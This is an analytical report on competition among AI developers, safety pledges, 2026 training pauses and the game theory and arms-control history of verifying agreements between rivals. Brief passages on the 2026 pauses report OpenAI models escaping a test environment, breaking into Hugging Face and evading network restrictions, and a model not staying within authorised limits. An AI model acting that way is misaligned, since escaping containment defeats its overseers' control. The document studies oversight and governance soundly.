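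Readers also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old policy, which stated that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safeguards fell behind. Some readers took this as a description of how the policy would work rather than an unbreakable promise. But in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Rivals would have had good reason to discount such an ambiguous promise even before Anthropic withdrew it.

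### Delayed laws and new ones

Governments can lower standards for the same reason as companies, if they fear strict rules will drive business abroad. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In July 2026 an amending law took effect that delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

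European officials had presented the changes as part of an effort to make the EU more competitive, but they also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Either reason would explain a delay of 12 to 16 months. If the EU postpones the duties again after the standards are ready, the technical explanation will be much harder to believe. The delay is also weak evidence that standards for frontier models are being lowered, because the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and stayed in force.

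American states have meanwhile added rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. There are already signs of a California effect. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit both the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One document for both jurisdictions costs less to produce than two, as does one car design for two markets.

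California's law makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but does little to stop the company from weakening it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had already applied to Anthropic's old promise, Anthropic could still have changed it, but would have had to explain why. It could have cited rivals going ahead as the reason.

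### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against a general decline in safety standards comes from the second half of 2026, when developers held back some of their most valuable work. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety by August 18. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also had problems, and announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

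On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, resuming on October 1, according to *Nach Hacks*, a report by the Swiss news site cash.ch. It then trained them without internet access, on stored copies of web pages. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own training environments, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

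These decisions probably hurt OpenAI, but how much is uncertain. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Eleven days is about a tenth of that gap, but might matter more against a close rival such as Anthropic. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A company in that position gives up less by pausing, because it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. The security incident adequately explains why OpenAI stopped when it did, but the shortage makes the pause weaker evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would sacrifice for safety.

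Anthropic later announced a slower schedule too, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that outsiders had seen neither the original date nor the new one. The critic still believes Anthropic did delay something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It continued its commercial releases in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

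All of these pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic came after their own models had misbehaved, or amid intense public attention to such incidents. They show that a visible accident can lead a company to pause for weeks at a time despite competitive pressure. A promise to pause would matter most when a danger has been predicted but has not yet occurred, and these pauses are poor evidence of what a company would do then.

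### Matching a rival's safeguards

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed his call for more oversight within hours, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside organisations. In this case a rival copied a higher standard, which is evidence of pressure to raise standards rather than race to the bottom.

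In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which safety practices spread through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is believable for practices that attract staff and don't slow a company down much, a description that fits outside evaluators better than a pause.

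Political pressure could explain the same agreements. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that politics forced OpenAI to act. California had also just sued OpenAI, alleging that it had 80 incidents involving a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI made its first pledge before the accord, so the accord cannot have caused that pledge, though it may have made it harder to abandon.

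### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has outside experts grade developers on their safety practices. In December 2025 they graded eight companies, using public material and, for five of the companies, survey answers. Few grades were above a C, as Fortune (2025) reported, and every company received a D or an F for its plans to control AI far more capable than people.

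The next edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators. The highest grade was a C+, with Anthropic scoring 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

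The grades measure governance and disclosure as well as technical work, so they don't show how safely any model behaves. A company can also rise in the ranking because others got worse. The reviewers' finding about pause commitments is more informative than the overall scores, because they found the same change at four rival companies. Meta and xAI took different paths in the same market, which suggests that competition doesn't determine everything.

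### How much competition explains

The documents are good evidence that competition has weakened one standard, the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI's clause refers to rivals explicitly, and Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its pledge. Companies have reasons to exaggerate this cause, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise had become burdensome. But the explanation also fits the incentives, and four leading developers have retreated in the same direction.

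The case that safety practice as a whole has declined is much weaker. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has made its monitoring, outside evaluation and limits on internet access stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards from training to release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary, OpenAI accepts that its demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour will slow releases. The recent incidents give some reason to doubt that these measures have kept pace with more dangerous models.

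Calls for common rules are ambiguous evidence too, because companies would make them whether they were trapped in a race or wanted to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of the latter, arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of his proposals and small ones can't. That objection is stronger against audits and paperwork than against Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, because the wait would slow the fastest developers most.

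OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. If that is the main obstacle, a company should be willing to restore a promise to pause on condition that named rivals make the same promise and let someone check that they keep it. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep. The pledge required nothing of Anthropic while its rivals stayed out, so they could have learned whether competition or reluctance was holding the company back only by accepting the condition.

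## When a commitment between rivals holds

If Anthropic's rivals had accepted its conditional pledge to slow down, each company would have had to decide repeatedly whether to keep its word. States that sign a treaty face the same decision. No court can force a great power to comply, so an agreement between rivals has to be self-enforcing, which means each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given what it expects the others to do.

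### The basic condition

Suppose state A receives a benefit C in every period in which an agreement holds. A period might be a year, or the time between two inspections. If A cheats for one period, it gains an extra G, and the verifier catches it with probability p. If A is caught, the other side abandons the agreement permanently, and A receives only P in every later period. A cares less about the future, so it values a benefit in the next period at d times the same benefit today, where d is between 0 and 1.

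Getting caught costs A the difference C − P in every later period. A counts the first of these losses at d times its face value, the second at d², the third at d³ and so on, and that series adds up to d/(1 − d). A runs this risk with probability p, so it complies if

G ≤ d·p·(C − P) / (1 − d)

The condition is the same if A plans to cheat in every period until the verifier catches it, because each period repeats the same gamble.

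With C = 10, P = 4 and G = 8, A would lose 54 from the agreement's collapse if d is 0.9, so a detection probability p of about 0.15 is enough to deter A from cheating. If d is 0.6, A would lose only 9, and p has to be about 0.89. When d is below about 0.57, A would cheat even if it were certain to get caught.

In an AI agreement, C is what A gains from safer models in other countries and from not having to race. G is what a period of secret training or deployment would add. P is usually the payoff of going back to the race, though the other side can lower it with sanctions, such as cutting off A's supply of chips. If sanctions lowered P from 4 to 1, the required p would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 for the patient state and from 0.89 to 0.59 for the impatient one. A government that expects to lose power next year has a low d, and so does a company that is running out of money.

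The probability p must include the chance that the other side acts on a violation, as well as the chance that it discovers one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on other states' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. A potential cheat who believes this will be less deterred, whether or not it is fair to Washington. If A expects the other side to act on half of the violations that inspectors find, the required detection probability doubles to 0.30 when d is 0.9. When d is 0.6, it would have to be 1.78, which is impossible.

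Both sides must also want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that this comes before the question of enforcement, and that each side weighs the shared benefits of a deal against its wish for the best possible terms. Patience makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives a state that expects to live with the terms for decades more reason to hold out for better ones.

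The condition leaves out false alarms, which can end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### When discovery comes after breakout

The basic condition assumes that the other side can always push A back to P. It can't do that once A has broken out. Suppose that a secret programme takes several periods to succeed, and that success gives A a lead worth T in every later period, whatever the others do. If the verifier finds the programme in time, A gets P instead. Let q be the probability of discovery within the breakout time. Leaving aside discounting within that time, A complies if

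q ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

If C and P stay the same but the gain of 8 becomes permanent, T is 18 and q has to be at least 57% to deter A. Inspectors with a 15% chance of finding the programme in each period have a 62% chance overall if breakout takes six periods, which is enough, but only 28% if it takes two. With two periods, they would need a 35% chance in each.

The discount factor no longer appears. Patience made the basic condition easier to meet, but a patient state also highly values a permanent lead.

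Inspectors have less than the full breakout time to find a violation. If breakout takes six months, and the other side needs one month to confirm a finding, one to agree on a response and two to restart its own programme, the inspectors have two months.

It is unclear whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Leads between companies have so far lasted months, but a developer whose models did most of its research might pull ahead faster than others could copy it. Designers should probably plan for the shortest breakout time members consider plausible, because a government's temptation to cheat and its fear that others will both depend on how quickly it believes breakout could happen.

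### Unequal parties, new governments and more players

The condition differs for each party, and the party with the weakest reasons to comply determines how much verification the agreement needs. Suppose that state B would get 7 per period without the agreement instead of 4, perhaps because it expects to win the race. With d at 0.9, a detection probability of 0.15 still deters A, but deterring B requires 0.30. The two states can lower this requirement by changing the terms, which may be easier than doubling the inspections. If A gives B a concession worth 1.5 per period, such as access to safety research, a probability of about 0.20 deters both.

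A possible change of government makes the condition harder to meet, even if today's leaders are sincere. Let h be the probability, in each period, that a new government abandons the agreement and both sides return to P. Then d becomes d(1 − h), because a cheat risks losing only the benefits the agreement would otherwise have continued to provide. If d is 0.9, a 10% chance of abandonment lowers it to 0.81 and raises the required p from 0.15 to 0.31. A one-in-three chance lowers it to 0.6, and the required p is again 0.89. This is a reason to put a commitment into domestic law, where the next government would have to repeal it openly.

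Political change can also help. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty around leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's summary. Uncertainty about a rival's next leader could make a government both keener to sign an agreement and less sure that it would last.

Compliance is harder to maintain when an agreement has more members. If each of two members has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that both comply is 90%. With ten members it is 60%. Retaliation also becomes harder to target. When one of two members cheats, the other can suspend the agreement and hurt only the violator. If one of ten cheats, a return to the race also punishes the members that complied, so they may prefer to overlook the breach. A larger agreement therefore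 needs a response aimed only at the violator, such as cutting its chip supply. Progress by states outside the agreement also reduces what members gain from holding back.

### Inspections that reassure and inspections that expose

In the calculations so far, designers can raise p if they spend enough. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why rivals often refuse to allow this.

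The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its economic output. Rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that arming would produce and save the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they seldom do, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting the other side inspect.

In their model, a monitoring state offers benefits to a host state that promises not to arm. In any period the host can secretly invest in weapons at a cost k, and the effort succeeds with probability a. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the monitor detects it with probability p. Let W be what the host gains from success, compared with what it would get as punishment. Let V be the value that the deal creates for the two sides together, which is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward. In simplified notation, the host will not cheat in secret if

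d[a + p(1 − a)]V ≥ d·a·W − k

The left side is the reward that the host can expect to lose, either because the monitor detects the effort or because the effort succeeds and the new weapons become obvious to everyone. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost. The faster a secret effort can succeed, the more likely the monitor must be to detect it. If V = 1, W = 5, k = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the monitor needs a 32% chance of detecting an effort that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20%, the monitor needs an 86% chance of detecting it.

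Sometimes satellites and spies reveal enough for the two sides to make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the host has to open itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the host was arming, some deal would always be possible, even if the host could arm quickly and the monitor could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the monitor would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. Both sides would have saved the cost of arming until the breach.

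In practice, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn things that would help their own side attack it. The monitor may then gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement, and it can't credibly promise not to. The host therefore has to allow enough access to reassure the monitor without endangering itself. If the monitor needs a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and the host can safely allow enough access for 75%, they can agree on any level in between. If the host can safely allow only enough for 50%, they can't reach a deal, although both would have gained from one.

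The severity of this trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear material at a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs would be harder to monitor, because the work is quick and small-scale, looks like ordinary explosives testing, and could take place at many military bases. The trade-off also depends on the host country. Inspections harm security less where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on most things than where the army owns the sites and the government has much else to hide.

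Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Still, the cases differ enough to make the mechanism credible. The basic model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

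Frontier AI has several of the features that make the trade-off severe. A forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one. The same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that states don't want to limit valuable civilian uses when they restrict military ones. The secrets are also in the same buildings as the evidence. An inspector who reads a developer's code to check what it is training could learn a method that speeds up AI development in the inspector's own country. The inspection would then threaten the host and increase the monitor's temptation to race. Counting chips reveals much less than reading code, so the trade-off should be milder for a limit on the number of chips than for a rule about what a model may learn. Managed access is meant to widen the range in which both sides can agree.

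### What a good compliance record proves

States keep most of their treaties, and scholars disagree about what to infer from that. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that breaches usually happen because the text is ambiguous or because the government lacks the money, skill or authority to do what it promised, and are seldom calculated gambles. On this view, threats are of little use, and a treaty body should spend its effort on clarifying the rules, settling disputes and helping members that cannot comply.

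Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has had little to do with it. But they argue that states choose which treaties to write, and often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Almost all drivers would similarly obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour. In the basic condition, a treaty of this kind has a G close to zero, so states keep it even if p is also zero. Their compliance is therefore very weak evidence of what they would do under a treaty that gave them a strong reason to cheat.

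This objection is hard to answer for agreements that would slow AI development. Most leading developers already publish safety frameworks, so perfect compliance with an agreement to publish them would be weak evidence that the same companies would delay a profitable model. A modest agreement may still be useful if it gives inspectors experience that raises p for a more demanding one, but its compliance record wouldn't show that the demanding one needs less enforcement.

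The Chayes explanation also matters for AI. Two states may honestly disagree about whether internal use of a model counts as deployment, and a government may not know what one of its companies is running in a rented data center abroad. A penalty can't deter a breach the violator doesn't know it is committing. An agreement therefore needs ways both to correct mistakes and to punish cheating, which is difficult because a cheat will usually claim to have made a mistake.

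### How compute growth shortens the time to respond

The conditions described so far stay the same from one period to the next. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause whose conditions get harder to meet over time, even if nobody cheats.

In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months, while safety research continues. The follower is six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. A follower that cheated at the start would therefore need 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that had stopped, so the leader would have 12 months to find out and respond.

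The pause doesn't stop either country from adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After two years of perfect compliance, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, although neither country's AI has improved.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. By the breakout condition, the verifier needs a (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) chance, or about 32%, of finding a secret programme before it succeeds. If there is less time to find it, the verifier has to work faster to keep the same chance, which costs more. If monitoring costs a country more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, it would rather race.

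| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (expected findings per month if someone cheats) | Payoff of cooperation after monitoring costs (a race pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement would end sooner, at month 10.9. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and would last until month 25.5.

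Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up 4.4 months from the start. The two could never sustain an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, but they could begin one at half that cost.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A government that worries about reckless rivals would want a much higher chance of discovery and would have to pay more to get it.

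The leader's threat to resume racing if the follower cheats has to be believable too. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the scenario from which he took his figures for AI progress, the chance is 80%. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so the threat is empty and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Relying on the threat of renewed racing therefore leaves open how the two countries would get through the first six months.

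Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The main example keeps the leader's opportunity to cheat fixed. If it also grows with compute, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. The model includes only the financial costs of monitoring and leaves out the exposure of secrets that concerned Coe and Vaynman.

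The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the dates. If compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret programme gets faster and needs less time to catch up. An agreement that also limited the growth of each side's computing capacity would make that time shrink more slowly, and one that stopped the growth would keep it from shrinking.

### Slow news and hidden capabilities

Gan's countries negotiate and pay for a verifier. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether rival firms could restrain themselves just by watching each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

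*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until one stops, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As the technology advances, so does the risk of a disaster that would end all profits, and that risk disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop eventually, but competition makes them stop later. In one of the paper's examples, firms that didn't compete for market share would stop when the rate of disaster reached 0.3, while competing firms may continue until it reaches 0.8.

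The result is worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind a rival that hasn't noticed, and meanwhile the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news prevents this but creates another temptation, to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop under any circumstances. If they trust each other too little, they always race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, modest improvements in monitoring can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. One way around this problem is for both firms to stop on an agreed date, so that neither has to go first.

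The hidden-capabilities result that Gan's earlier paper cites comes from a second model. In it, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop its AI. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the effective rate of disaster in a race:

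- below (1 − g)(α − β), they race, because the risk is worth taking for them;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research;
- above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, and keeping pace is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the situation between them resembles a stag hunt. In one example, a leader that briefly slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

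The paper then adds a delay between a firm developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before the other responds, so in the middle range restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster, the longest tolerable delay is 0.20 units of time if the disaster rate is 0.7, and 0.61 if it is 0.9. The units don't correspond to calendar time, but firms can tolerate about three times as long a period of secrecy when the danger is greater. Racing also remains a stable outcome however short the delay, so transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

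Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on AI models before their release. This is a better argument for embedded evaluators than the general claim that openness builds trust, because it specifies that evaluators need to report how capable the unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. But Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a hidden AI system creates no risk until its release, which is doubtful because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

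Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Gan's it can destroy the threat that sustains the agreement. This difference probably arises from the rewards for cheating. A cheater in Gan's model gains full strategic control if nobody responds, while one in Fudenberg and Koh's gains a larger share of profits that a disaster would wipe out. An agreement between companies may be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, and one between rival governments closer to Gan's.

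### Conditions a designer can test

Nobody knows the true values of C, G or d for a real government, but a designer can use low and high estimates to check the following conditions for each party and see which condition fails first.

- The agreement changes what the party does. Ask what it would do next year without the agreement. If the answer is "the same", compliance will be excellent and will prove nothing.
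- The party expects to lose more from getting caught than it gains by cheating. Use the chance that others will actually respond, which is lower than the chance that inspectors will notice.
- Detection, confirmation, decision and response fit within the shortest plausible breakout time. Governments can measure the last three in an exercise with a simulated violation.
- The states that have to respond would be better off responding than looking away, even if the response means a return to a dangerous race.
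- The least access that would satisfy the monitor is below the most that the host can safely allow. Each side could give its figure to a mediator in confidence.
- The agreement still holds in its last month, with the computing capacity that each side will have by then. If it doesn't, shorten it, limit the growth of compute, or schedule stricter monitoring for later periods.
- It survives a realistic chance that the next government will withdraw.
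- Members still prefer the agreement if the most capable outsider keeps advancing at its present speed.
- Engineers and lawyers from rival states, working separately, reach the same verdicts on a set of borderline cases. Where they differ, the text needs more work before anyone signs it.

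## Lessons from treaties whose violations were hard to see

Governments have had to meet several of these conditions before, in treaties on weapons and pollution. An underground bomb test can be mistaken for an earthquake, and a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Seven older treaties dealt with violations that were hard to detect, with very different results.

### Counting inspections for a nuclear test ban

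The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground test may do little except shake the ground. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that experts from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and considered a network of 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. They didn't settle who would work at the posts or who would order an inspection when a signal could have come from either a bomb or an earthquake.

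The United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors there. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, a single secret test would have had a 20% chance of inspection under the American quota and 3% under the three inspections the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds were probably better.

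The United States gradually asked for fewer inspections. President Kennedy told Khrushchev in a letter, published by the American Presidency Project, that the number had been cut from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that each side's final number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and didn't come from seismology. The two sides also hadn't agreed on how an inspection would work. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, an example of the trade-off between access and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

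In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The American and British negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. It took effect that October and ended the three signatories' atmospheric tests, a large gain for public health. But the arms race continued through underground testing, which became routine.

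An AI agreement could easily repeat this. A limit on the largest training runs is easier to verify than a limit on how companies use finished models internally. If negotiators limit only training runs because that is easier, the agreement may bring a real benefit but also push the riskiest work into internal use, which nobody would check.

### A measurement that became an accusation

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Seismic stations around the world could readily detect an explosion of that size, but measuring its yield was difficult. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains how the measurement went wrong. Van der Vink and Paine both opposed the American government's handling of the issue, and Paine worked for an environmental group, but their technical account is detailed enough to check.

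Analysts convert the size of a seismic wave into the size of the bomb with the formula

M = A + B log q + bias

where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from past tests. The last term corrects for local rock. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb looks bigger when it goes off in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about this since the 1960s, when their Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska into one of 300 kilotons.

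In 1977 a US Air Force review panel adopted a geological correction to its yield estimates for Soviet nuclear tests that was about half as large as the data suggested. The panel wanted to be sure of never underestimating a test, but the small correction made lawful tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced the accusations to this error while the government was still making them.

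Officials also misread the margin of error, which they gave as a factor of two. This meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below and the same chance of measuring 600 or above, and a country that cheated couldn't choose the direction of the error. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor of K, the combination is accurate to within a factor of K raised to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of two give a factor of about 1.5.

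Known yields from each test site would have settled the correction. The treaty required the two governments to exchange them only after ratification, and doubts about measurement were one reason the US Senate hadn't consented. The governments didn't exchange them until June 1988. That summer they also ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits this work with making ratification possible, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) dates the ratification to December 1990. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably mattered as much as the measurements.

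The experiment also embarrassed its American sponsors, who preferred to measure yield with a cable placed in a hole beside the bomb and crushed by the shock wave. At the Nevada test, the cable measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic measurements put it at 140. The American negotiator insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. The cable also has to be in place before the explosion, so it cannot help find undeclared tests.

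Anyone who estimates a training run's compute from outside will need a similar correction. The formula includes the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieves only 30%, the verifier will overestimate the run by a third and may accuse a developer that complied. Before an agreement took effect, states could measure some training runs together, with the true figure known to both. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. AI chips and training methods change much faster than the rock under Nevada, so the states would have to repeat the measurements for each new generation.

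### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 of them. It was harder to verify that production had stopped, because a Soviet factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20 still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage.

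The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates and perimeter day and night, but could not go inside. They measured railcars large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray scanner later showed the length of the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. That 20-centimetre difference let inspectors tell the two missiles apart while learning little else about the factory's work. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors.

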